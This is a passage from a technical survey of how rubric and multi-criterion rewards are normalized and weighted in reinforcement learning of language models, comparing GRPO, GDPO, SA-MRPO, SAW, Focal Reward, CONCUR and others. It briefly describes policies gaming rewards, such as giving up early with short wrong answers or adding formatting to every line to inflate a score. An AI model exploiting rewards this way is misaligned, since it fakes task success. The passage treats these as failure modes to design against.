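Even a weight that normalization does not cancel may have little effect on what the policy learns. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, using competition mathematics. The model received one yes-or-no reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the model with four different weights on length. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems, followed by the share of responses over the token limit.

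| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |

Halving the weight changed the share of responses over the length limit by less than one percentage point under either method. Lowering it to 0.25 raised the share more clearly, but the untrained model had exceeded the limit in 85.6 percent of its responses. None of the eight trained models matched the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4 percent, so even the lowest weight didn't make correctness the priority.

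Liu and colleagues attribute this to the two rewards differing in difficulty. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same rewards, its length score nearly reached the maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell at first.

### Why difficulty can defeat a weight

A weight controls how hard the update pushes towards a criterion, but the result also depends on how easily the policy can move. Since the average update under summed normalization follows $\sum_k w_k \nabla p_k$, a small step changes the pass rate $p_j$ of criterion j by

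$$\Delta p_j \propto \sum_k w_k\, \nabla p_j \cdot \nabla p_k$$

Suppose the gradient for length is five times as large as the gradient for correctness, because writing less is easier than reasoning better, and the two conflict mildly, with a cosine of −0.3. With equal weights, a step raises the length score by 23.5 units and lowers correctness by 0.5. With half the weight on length, the step raises length by 11 and correctness by 0.25, so length still improves 44 times as fast. Separate normalization changes only the weights, so the difference between the gradients remains.

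Once nearly every response is short, the length reward provides little further training signal. A lower weight may only have delayed that point, in which case runs with different weights would eventually produce similar results.

Problems that the model can't solve make the weight even less effective. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, only length distinguishes them. Normalizing the summed reward then cancels the length weight completely, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. GDPO reduces the length advantage to a quarter before normalizing across the batch, but length is still the only signal in that group.

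GDPO's extra weight on rare failures also favors brevity once long responses become rare. If 15 of 16 responses are short and 8 are correct, being short counts slightly more than twice as much as being correct, before the declared weights are applied. With a length weight of 0.5, a correct long response therefore still ranks below a wrong short one. With a length weight of 0.25, it ranks above.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

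Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward itself:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within the limit and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now earns nothing, and a problem that no response solves produces no update. The model can no longer raise its reward by giving up early. The results on AIME, again with accuracy first, were:

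| Length weight | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With a length weight of 1.0, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points and GRPO's by 3.1, and both models wrote more long responses. The increase in long responses was much smaller on MATH, an easier set of problems, where 2.7 percent of responses exceeded the length limit with GRPO and 1.4 percent with GDPO. This fits the explanation, since the conditioned reward removes the pressure to be brief mainly on problems the model fails.

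GDPO's lead of 4.4 points on AIME amounts to little more than one problem out of 30. But it also does better on average over five benchmarks, with 70.4 percent accuracy against 68.3 and 4.9 percent of responses over length against 10.7. A likely reason is that a wrong answer now earns neither reward. If 15 of 16 responses are correct and short and the last is wrong, GDPO gives the last one −7.75 before the batch step, compared with −3.87 if it were correct but too long. GRPO gives it −3.87 in both cases. Centring the totals without dividing by their standard deviation would also make a wrong answer count for more, so this benefit doesn't require separate normalization.

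Liu and colleagues report that the length weight works more predictably with the conditioned reward. Under GRPO, the over-length share on AIME does rise steadily as the weight falls, but under GDPO nearly all of the change comes between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

Rubrics often contain similar dependencies. In the earlier medical example, conditioning could award the point for a dose only if the answer also names the drug. But the designer has to know which criteria depend on which, and if the policy rarely meets a condition, the dependent criterion is inactive in most groups.

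### Weights that follow the training

Some methods adjust the weights during training so that the designer doesn't have to guess which criteria will be hard. The simplest rule reduces the weight of a criterion as its average score approaches the maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, call this saturation-aware reweighting, or SA-MRPO. They compute each reward's saturation $s_k$ from its batch mean $\bar r_k$ and its known bounds, and multiply the separately normalized scores $z_{ik}$ by the new weight:

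$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k (1-s_k)^\gamma z_{ik}$$

GDPO's batch step comes next. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives GDPO. If format has a mean of 0.95 and correctness has a mean of 0.40, their headroom is 0.05 and 0.60. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal declared weights, correctness gets 12 times the weight of format.

The new weights can reverse the direction of an update. A response with advantages of +2 for format and −1 for correctness has a total advantage of +1 under GDPO, but 2 × 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.50 with the new weights. Wang and colleagues derive the value of $\gamma$ at which the sign changes, which is 0.28 here.

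The experiments compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five mathematics benchmarks in three configurations, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but it exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. Each configuration had only one training run. On code, with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors, SA-MRPO raised the test pass rate on three of four benchmarks, by at most 2.3 points.

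A second approach uses the spread of the scores as well as their average. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, the batch standard deviation divided by the batch mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

The weight $\omega_k$ multiplies either the raw rewards before they are summed or, under GDPO, the normalized scores. A designer can multiply $\omega_k by their own weights, but under GDPO those weights must also be applied after normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

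He and colleagues trained models to call tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Correctness levelled off by about step 30, while format only started to improve around then. A designer who lowered the weight on format because it seemed easier to learn would have been mistaken.

The gains in tool-calling accuracy were small. For a 3-billion-parameter model, SAW raised accuracy from 36.27 to 36.35 percent with summed normalization and from 35.58 to 36.62 percent with GDPO. In a summarization task, where a judge scored quality and conciseness out of 10 each, SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with summed normalization and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. Summed normalization with SAW matched GDPO without it, which suggests that better weights can provide some of the benefit of changing the order of calculation. These figures average four evaluations of each trained model,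 so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3 percent to the time per training step, while a method that computes a separate gradient for each reward added about 160 to 190 percent.

Focal Reward, which Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, designed specifically for rubrics, changes the weights before summing and leaves the calculation of the advantage alone. A judge compares the responses to a prompt in pairs and scores both on every criterion from 0 to 10. The weighted scores decide who wins each comparison, and a response's wins and losses add up to its base reward $R_i$. The method then estimates how well the better responses meet each criterion:

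$$P_k = \sum_i q_i\,\frac{\bar s_{ik}}{10}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde w_k \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^\gamma$$

Here $\bar s_{ik}$ is response i's average score on criterion k, and $q_i$ weights responses with higher rewards more heavily. With groups of eight and $T = 10$, the best possible response counts about 16 times as much as the worst possible one. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every weight above zero. The method scales the new weights so that they have the same total as the old ones, then recomputes the rewards from the judge's existing scores.

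Huang and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ and tested three models on six benchmarks. They report that in each of the 18 comparisons, the better of two versions of Focal Reward beat the best fixed weighting. The average gain per model ranged from 1.38 to 2.50 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria rose from 39.2 to 47.4 percent, while the rate on easy ones fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. The mean score over all criteria barely changed, from 8.48 to 8.52, so the main effect was a better balance between criteria. Responses also became about 20 percent shorter.

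### When does a criterion need attention?

The three methods give a criterion more weight under different conditions. SA-MRPO does so when the criterion's average score is low, SAW when the spread of its scores is large relative to their average, and Focal Reward when even the better responses fail to meet it.

Their effects are easy to compare for yes-or-no criteria if every prompt has the same pass rate p and groups are very large. The table shows how much meeting a criterion adds to the score, relative to a criterion with a pass rate of 1/2. The last row assumes all responses are equally good and ignores the small constant.

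| Method | Weight on each verdict | Pass rate 1/100 | Pass rate 99/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed normalization | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate normalization | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | $1/\sqrt{p}$ | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| SAW with summed normalization | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| SAW with separate normalization | $1/p$ | 50.0 | 0.51 |
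| Focal Reward, γ = 2 | $(1-p)^2$ | 3.92 | 0.0004 |

SA-MRPO and SAW remove the extra weight that separate normalization gives to nearly mastered criteria, but they increase the extra weight on rare successes. Focal Reward reduces the weight of a mastered criterion to nearly zero and gives rare successes less weight than SA-MRPO and SAW do.

SAW's evidence also depends on how the designer words a criterion. If 90 percent of responses avoid an error, a criterion for avoiding it has a coefficient of variation of 0.33, while a negatively weighted criterion for committing it has a coefficient of 3. The second wording therefore gets nine times the weight for the same verdicts. This happens because adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, a problem that He and colleagues acknowledge.

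SA-MRPO and SAW average over the whole batch, which works for rewards that apply to every prompt, such as format or length. But in a rubric, the third criterion may concern limewater on one prompt and a drug dose on the next, so its batch average describes neither. Focal Reward avoids this by using only the responses to one prompt.

Focusing on the better responses also seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues let all responses influence the estimate equally, the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 48.62 to 46.70, close to the 46.15 obtained with fixed equal weights.

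Wang and colleagues compared the three approaches on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and brevity. They adapted Focal Reward to work without pairwise comparisons, used the GDPO version of SAW, and set $\gamma = 0.75$ for SA-MRPO.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% | 574 |
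| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

Accuracy rises with response length among the trained models, so part of the gain over GDPO probably comes from putting less weight on brevity. A fairer test would include GDPO with a lower fixed weight on length. The models trained with SA-MRPO and SAW produced responses of almost the same length, and the 2.5-point difference between them is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs.

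Changing the weights automatically can also override the designer's priorities. With $\gamma = 1$, an essential criterion with a declared weight of 1.0 and a mean of 0.95 drops to a weight of 0.05, while an optional one with a declared weight of 0.3 and a mean of 0.40 drops only to 0.18. Few designers would accept this reversal if the essential criterion were a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

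A low score can also reflect a faulty judge or an impossible requirement. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of fault by setting 30 percent of the length rewards to zero, regardless of response length. This makes the model appear worse at brevity than it is, so SA-MRPO and SAW can give brevity too much weight. In this test, however, correctness fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, which uses fixed weights, compared with 2.3 with SAW and 2.1 with SA-MRPO at $\gamma = 0.75$, with one run per method.

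## When dividing by each criterion's spread misleads training

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every active criterion the same spread, whatever caused the original spread. A real gap in quality, a gap of a hundredth of a point and a judge's mistake can therefore all end up the same size. Several 2026 papers describe cases where this harms training, and most propose a fix.

### Tiny differences count in full

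Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, study training in which each task has a primary reward, such as a correct answer, and auxiliary rewards, such as one for brevity. A gate stops a failed response from earning more on an auxiliary reward than on the primary one. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and one has a length score that is lower than the others' by d. With G−1 in the standard deviation, that response lies 7d/8 below the mean and the standard deviation is d/√8. Its normalized score is therefore

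$$\frac{-7d/8}{d/\sqrt{8}} = -\frac{7}{\sqrt{8}} \approx -2.47$$

The gap d cancels, so the response gets −2.47 before GDPO's batch step whether its length score is lower by 0.01 or by 0.5. If another group has four correct responses with full scores for length and four wrong ones that earn nothing, each wrong response gets only −1.87. The correct response is therefore penalized more for being slightly too long than the wrong responses are in the second group.

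Summed normalization has the same problem in the first group, because only length varies there. The two methods differ when correctness varies too. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, there is no gate, and every response has a length score of 1.00 except one correct response with 0.99. Separate normalization gives that response an advantage of −1.54 and the wrong ones −0.58, so a correct answer ranks last. Summed normalization gives it +0.92 and the wrong ones −0.94. The risk comes from graded scores, such as length, a reward model's rating or a judge's probabilities, because yes-or-no criteria can't produce gaps this small.

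Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. The primary reward for writing was a summed rubric score, so their results concern how a rubric total combines with other rewards, not how its criteria combine with each other. Late in GDPO training of the 4-billion-parameter model, 16 percent of the mathematics groups used for updates contained only correct responses, so length was the only signal in those groups. Setting the auxiliary weights to zero raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

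Their repair, CONCUR, adjusts the normalized auxiliary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions. A response with a higher primary score can't have a lower auxiliary score, and responses with the maximum primary score must have equal auxiliary scores. Suppose three responses have primary scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and normalized length scores of 0, −1 and +1. The second response has a higher primary score than the first but a lower length score, so CONCUR replaces both length scores with their average, −0.5. The third keeps its +1. When all eight responses are correct, the second condition sets every length score to zero.

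The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks and then on all 15 benchmarks. The CONCUR column is for the version that always applies both conditions.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 41.6 / 54.7 | 41.3 / 54.3 | 48.8 / 58.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 45.7 / 57.9 | 46.6 / 58.4 | 56.4 / 64.0 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 50.9 / 55.3 | 50.2 / 53.9 | 56.5 / 59.1 |

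GRPO and GDPO do about equally badly at mathematics, so the order of summing and dividing can't be the main cause. Dividing by the spread can't be the sole cause either, because GRPO without it still scored more than six points below training with no auxiliary rewards. Halving the auxiliary weights under GDPO recovered much less of the loss than removing them did. The more likely cause is that all these methods reward brevity among correct answers, and dividing by the spread makes this worse when the lengths differ little.

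CONCUR requires the designer to name one reward that outranks the rest. It suits a rubric with one essential criterion and several style criteria better than a rubric of ten equally important facts. Leng and colleagues warn that the first condition is wrong if a large difference in an auxiliary reward should outweigh a small difference in the primary reward.

### Noise takes a larger share

A small spread may also consist mostly of judge errors. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, write a reward as a true part that depends on the response plus a random error with standard deviation σ. For a prompt with G responses, they prove that

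$$\mathrm{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}}}{\sigma}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error in its estimate. Reward variance (RV) is the variance of the observed rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that noise dominates the update when reward variance is low relative to reward noise.

The bound is weaker than it looks because RV includes the random error. If v is the variance of the true part, RV equals v + σ², so the bound never falls below √G, which is 4 in a group of 16. Random error adds nothing to the true gradient, so a small change to the proof lets √v replace √RV in the numerator. This gives a tighter bound, √G·√v/σ, which falls to zero as the true differences disappear.

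Both bounds describe a single reward that is centred but not divided by its spread. Dividing one criterion by a fixed number scales its signal and noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. Adding up the normalized criteria causes the harm, because it gives a noisy criterion as much influence as a reliable one.

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of two uncorrelated criteria, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first and 0.02 on the second. In a large group, errors make up 2 percent of the variance in the sum of the raw scores. Normalizing each criterion separately before summing raises that share to 44 percent, because the second criterion then contributes half of the variance, and 86 percent of its variance is error.

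In the MO-GRPO bandit experiment, by contrast, dividing by the spread reduced the noise because the noisiest reward had the largest spread. Division therefore helps when the noise is in the criteria that vary a lot, but not when it is in those that vary little.

With yes-or-no criteria, the danger is greatest once the policy has mastered most of the rubric. Suppose all 16 responses in a group meet ten criteria, and the judge has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly marking each criterion as failed for each response. Then 96 percent of groups will contain at least one false failure. If it is the only failure on its criterion, separate normalization puts that response's advantage on the criterion 4.13 below that of the other responses, as with the rare failures discussed earlier. This gap is about twice as large as for a real failure on a criterion that half the group meets. Summed normalization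 penalizes both failures equally.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues train only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Keeping the prompts that accounted for 90 percent of the reward variance raised the best success rate from 17 to 38 percent. Selecting prompts by response length instead gave 16 percent.

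The equivalent for rubrics would be to ignore a criterion in any group where its spread is very small. This could remove noise from graded scores. It would work less well for yes-or-no verdicts, because a group with one true success has the same variance as a group with one false success.

### Penalties that are usually zero

Some criteria have little variance by design. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes document pages. Its training reward has 34 terms, 12 of which are penalties that stay at zero unless the output contains a particular error. One penalizes formatting that the page does not have. Without this penalty, a model could raise its formatting score by styling every line, because that score only checks whether the page's bold, italic and other marks appear in the transcription.

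The model writes 12 transcriptions of each page. If only one has too much formatting, separate normalization gives it an advantage of −3.32 on the formatting penalty and gives the other 11 +0.30, however small the excess. That gap of 3.62 is nearly twice the gap on a yes-or-no quality score that half the transcriptions earn. The model can always avoid the penalty by using no formatting.

When Rangapur and colleagues normalized each criterion separately in a training run, the policy removed formatting from its responses. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it. When they applied the same normalization to stored groups of responses, part of the gradient moved onto the penalties. Their account is brief and covers only one run, but the failure closely matches the mechanism described above.

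Adding the raw terms also caused problems. In one run, the formatting term became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps. The table term's influence fell by half, and the table scores got worse. Rangapur and colleagues finally used hand-tuned weights with a safeguard that has the opposite effect to separate normalization. If a set of related terms has an average standard deviation below 0.05, the safeguard reduces the set's weight in proportion, to no less than 30 percent of its original value. At 0.03, for example, the terms keep 60 percent of their weight.

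They also designed a revised form of separate normalization with four changes:

- It leaves the penalties out of the normalization.
- It sets a floor under each standard deviation.
- It clips the normalized scores.
- It blends the result with the ordinary summed advantage.

On the stored groups, the four changes together removed the penalties' extra share of the gradient and gave more of the gradient to charts and tables. But Rangapur and colleagues have not trained a model with these changes, and they tested all four together, so it is unclear which ones matter.

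Rubrics contain similar terms, such as the Pitfall items that Gunjal and colleagues used. If these are exempt from normalization, their influence depends on their declared weights, so a rare but dangerous error needs a high weight.

### Rankings that no longer follow the declared reward

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), Alibaba's report on a model that plans mobile phone tasks, rejects separate normalization for a different reason. Dividing each component by its own spread can change which response ranks higher, as in the earlier group of 16, where a response that met one rare criterion outranked one that met two common criteria.

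The model's reward depends on how often the responses in a group succeed. Groups with little success get a bonus for partial progress, and groups with mixed results are scored on success alone. Only groups with a high success rate also pay a small penalty for execution cost:

$$R_i = s_i - \lambda e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $e_i$ is the cost, and λ is a small weight, for example 0.1.

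The objection about rankings is weak for this reward. If costs run from 0 to 1, every success ranks above every failure under the declared reward. With separate normalization, the success term puts each success at least 2 above each failure. Two responses' normalized costs can differ by at most √(2G), so if λ is applied after normalization, cost can't outweigh success in any group of fewer than 200 responses, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if λ is applied before normalization, where it cancels, or if several components have similar weights, as they often do in a rubric.

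The stronger reason for the report's own method concerns the size of the advantages. When every response succeeds, only cost differs, so summed normalization cancels λ, just as it cancelled the length weight on problems that no response solved. The report therefore keeps the summed reward but sets a floor under the shared denominator in groups with high success:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\max\left(\mathrm{std}(R),\ \sqrt{p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})}\right)}$$

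The cost penalty starts at a success rate of $p_{\text{high}}$. If $p_{\text{high}}$ is 0.75, the floor is 0.43. The table shows the standard deviation of the advantages in a fully successful group with λ = 0.1, before any batch step.

| Standard deviation of cost | Summed normalization | Separate normalization | Summed, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0046 |

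Separate normalization preserves the weight λ but not the size of the cost differences, while the floor preserves both. Because all components share one denominator, the floor can't change the ranking within a group.

### Overlapping criteria count more than once

When two criteria describe nearly the same thing, any sum counts it twice, and equalizing the criteria's spreads can make this worse. Suppose two criteria always receive the same verdict, for example because one requires milky limewater and the other a visible change in the limewater. Both have a pass rate of 1/16, and a third, unrelated criterion has a pass rate of 1/2. In a large group, the raw total has a correlation of 0.70 with each duplicate and 0.72 with the third criterion, because the duplicates' low variance offsets the double counting. After separate normalization, the correlations are 0.89 with each duplicate and 0.45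 with the third criterion.

*CorrGRPO* is a method that takes account of correlations, though it does not remove this imbalance. It keeps the centred total but divides it by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group, and $\rho_{ll}$ is 1 for each active reward. If a designer enters the same reward twice, the numerator doubles. The denominator also doubles, from 1 to 2, because all four of its correlations are 1, so the advantage doesn't change.

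This works when the duplicates are the only rewards. If there is a third reward, the duplicates still count twice in the numerator, and the denominator only rescales the whole group. The paper proves that CorrGRPO leaves the direction of each group's reward gradient unchanged. It can make groups with strongly correlated criteria count less than other groups, but not reduce a duplicate's influence relative to another criterion.

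The rescaling may also be slight. In one of the paper's experiments, a model learning to write programs received one reward when a program ran without errors and another when it passed all tests. The share of programs that ran stayed near 94 percent, while the share that passed rose from 36 to 54 percent. Within a group with those rates, the correlation between the two rewards would rise from 0.19 to 0.27, and the denominator would grow by less than 4 percent.

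On code generation, CorrGRPO beat GRPO at all four model sizes, by an average of 0.8 to 4.2 points across four benchmarks. Smaller updates could explain part of this gain. The largest reward component in those experiments was a yes-or-no score with a weight of 0.6, so unless correlations are negative, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most about a third as large as GRPO's. This gives any penalty for moving away from the original model more influence.

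The method can also be added to GDPO, where it replaces the standard deviation in the batch step. This scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so the ranking of responses and the balance between prompts stay the same. If the normalized criteria have equal spreads across the batch, the correlations cancel and the factor is that common spread. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 48.88 percent on the code benchmarks without the addition and 48.21 percent with it.

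Reducing double counting requires a change to the weights themselves, as in MatrixReward. Merging the duplicates when writing the rubric would be simpler.

### Equalizing a judge's scores

Judges can also be more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measures this with a criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, which is the judge's average score for responses that truly meet criterion k minus its average score for those that don't. The score is the log-probability the judge assigns to "Yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "No".

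Criteria with larger gains count for more in a sum, but equalizing the gains made the ranking of responses less accurate in two tests. The paper used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that responses that met it averaged 1 and the others averaged 0. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 36.99 to 21.95 percent with a 27-billion-parameter judge on another dataset.

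To explain the drop, the paper splits the difference in average score between two responses i and j into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

$Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response i truly meets criterion k, $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the judge's score is from its average for responses with the same true verdict.

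Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 28, which average 16. Response i meets the first two and response j meets only the third. The base part favors i by 16/3, or about 5.3. The imbalance part favors j by 8, because j met the criterion with the largest gain. Without residuals, j wins by about 2.7 although it met fewer criteria. In the data from the smaller judge, the raw scores ordered 99.00 percent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response, but 86.44 percent when it favored the worse one.

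Equalizing the gains removes the imbalance part but enlarges some residuals, because when a criterion has a small gain, dividing by it magnifies the judge's inconsistencies. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to this.

Dividing by the standard deviation is similar but not equivalent. If a share θ of the responses meets the criterion, the variance of its scores is $\Delta_k^2\,\theta(1-\theta)$ plus the variance of the residuals. The standard deviation therefore grows with the residuals, which limits how much the division can magnify them. The table compares two criteria with gains of 20 and 5. Half the responses meet each one, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 in both cases.

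| Scaling | Gains | Standard deviations of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 20 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Divided by gain | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 1.79 and 0.89 | 0.45 and 0.89 |

Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the ratio between the gains from 4 to 2 and makes the second criterion's residuals twice, rather than four times, as large as the first's. The drop in accuracy is a reason for caution about separate normalization, but it doesn't measure the effect of that method, because the paper doesn't test dividing by each criterion's standard deviation.

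Its own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores without rescaling. It pools all the judge's scores for a prompt, across responses and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It uses the median of each cluster as a limit and moves any score outside the two limits to the nearer one, so no single criterion can separate two responses by more than the distance between the limits. It then averages the scores as usual.

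Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.30 to 77.22 percent with the smaller judge, and from 36.99 to 42.12 percent in the case where equalizing had done the most harm. In training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.24 on a writing benchmark with clipped scores, compared with 48.53 with probabilities and 45.83 with raw scores, over three runs per method. All three methods used summed normalization, so the results support limiting extreme scores but don't show how clipping compares with GDPO.

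### How the repairs differ

The table compares the repairs on one example, a group of eight responses in which four meet a yes-or-no criterion. On a second criterion, one of those four does worse than all the others, either by 0.01 on a graded score or by failing a yes-or-no check. The table shows how much advantage that response loses relative to an otherwise identical one, with standard deviations computed using G−1 and any batch step left out. For comparison, failing the first criterion lowers the advantage by 1.87 under separate normalization.

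| Method | Trails by 0.01 | Fails a yes-or-no check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate normalization | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Floor of 0.1 under the standard deviation | 0.10 | 2.83 |
| Normalized scores clipped at ±1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Second criterion exempt from normalization | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Equal blend with the summed advantage | 1.42 | 2.38 |
| Summed normalization | 0.02 | 1.93 |

Only the floor and the exemption properly handle the tiny gap. Clipping after normalization does not help, because the division has already made the two cases identical. Dual-Center Clipping avoids this by limiting the raw scores, which still show the size of each gap. Blending halves the excess, but a gap of 0.01 still counts three quarters as much as failing the first criterion.

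The floor does not help with the other problem, a single false failure on a yes-or-no criterion. In a group of 16, an active criterion's standard deviation is at least 0.24 (with G in the denominator), so a floor of 0.1 never takes effect. A floor of 0.4 would reduce the advantage lost by a lone failure from 4.13 to 2.50, and leave the loss at 2.00 for a criterion that half the group meets. With a floor of 0.5, the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no criterion can have, every criterion gets the same divisor, and the result is twice the centred weighted sum that Dr. GRPO uses.

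## Combining normalized criteria by something other than a sum

Floors, exemptions and clipping change how much each criterion adds to a response's advantage, but the advantage is still a sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In the limewater group, response B scored −1.00 for missing the observation but still ranked first because it scored +1.73 for naming calcium carbonate.

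*RVPO* calls it constraint neglect when high scores on other criteria make up for a failed requirement, such as safety or a fixed output format. This can happen whether rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. A designer may be happy for two minor facts to make up for a missing third, but compensation is a fault if good style makes up for a missing warning when it shouldn't.

### What a weighted sum can reach

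Reinforcement learning researchers studied how to combine several objectives long before rubric rewards. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) use the term "scalarization function" for a rule that turns several values into one number. If the rule is a weighted sum with known weights, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. However, optimizing a weighted sum cannot produce some policies, whatever the weights.

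In their example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with only one mineral, a site with only the other, or a site with less ore but both minerals. If the expected yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) tonnes and the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two sites has a weighted sum of 5 or more, while the mixed site has a weighted sum of 4. So no choice of weights ranks the mixed site first, although an owner with customers for both minerals might prefer it.

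Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" for the policies that some set of weights would select. The Pareto front, which is usually larger, contains every policy for which no other policy is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. The mixed site is on the front but not on the hull, so only a non-linear rule can select it. One such rule, the Tchebycheff function, measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point and counts the largest shortfall most. With suitable weights, it can select any policy on the front.

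A policy that acts at random can reach more combinations. Choosing between the first two sites by a coin toss yields 5 tonnes of each mineral on average, which beats the mixed site. Language models can mix in the same way because they sample their responses at random. The mixture may be as good as a balanced site for the mine, but it may not be as good as a balanced answer for patients.

### Average outcomes and individual outcomes

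Let $u$ be the utility function, which gives the value a user places on a vector of scores $\mathbf{r}$. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two goals:

$$u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{r})\right]$$

Scalarized expected returns is the utility $u$ of the average outcome, and expected scalarized returns is the average of the outcomes' utilities. They are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum but can differ otherwise, for example when a medical rubric requires a correct dose and a warning, and an answer is only as useful as the lower of its two scores.

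| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers have only the dose, half only the warning | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 percent have both, the rest neither | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first policy has the better averages but never produces a useful answer. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about treatments that trade a cure against side effects, since each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average over patients. According to *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), Roijers and colleagues recommend using the utility of the average when a policy runs many times and its returns accumulate, which is more typical of a mine than of a medical assistant.

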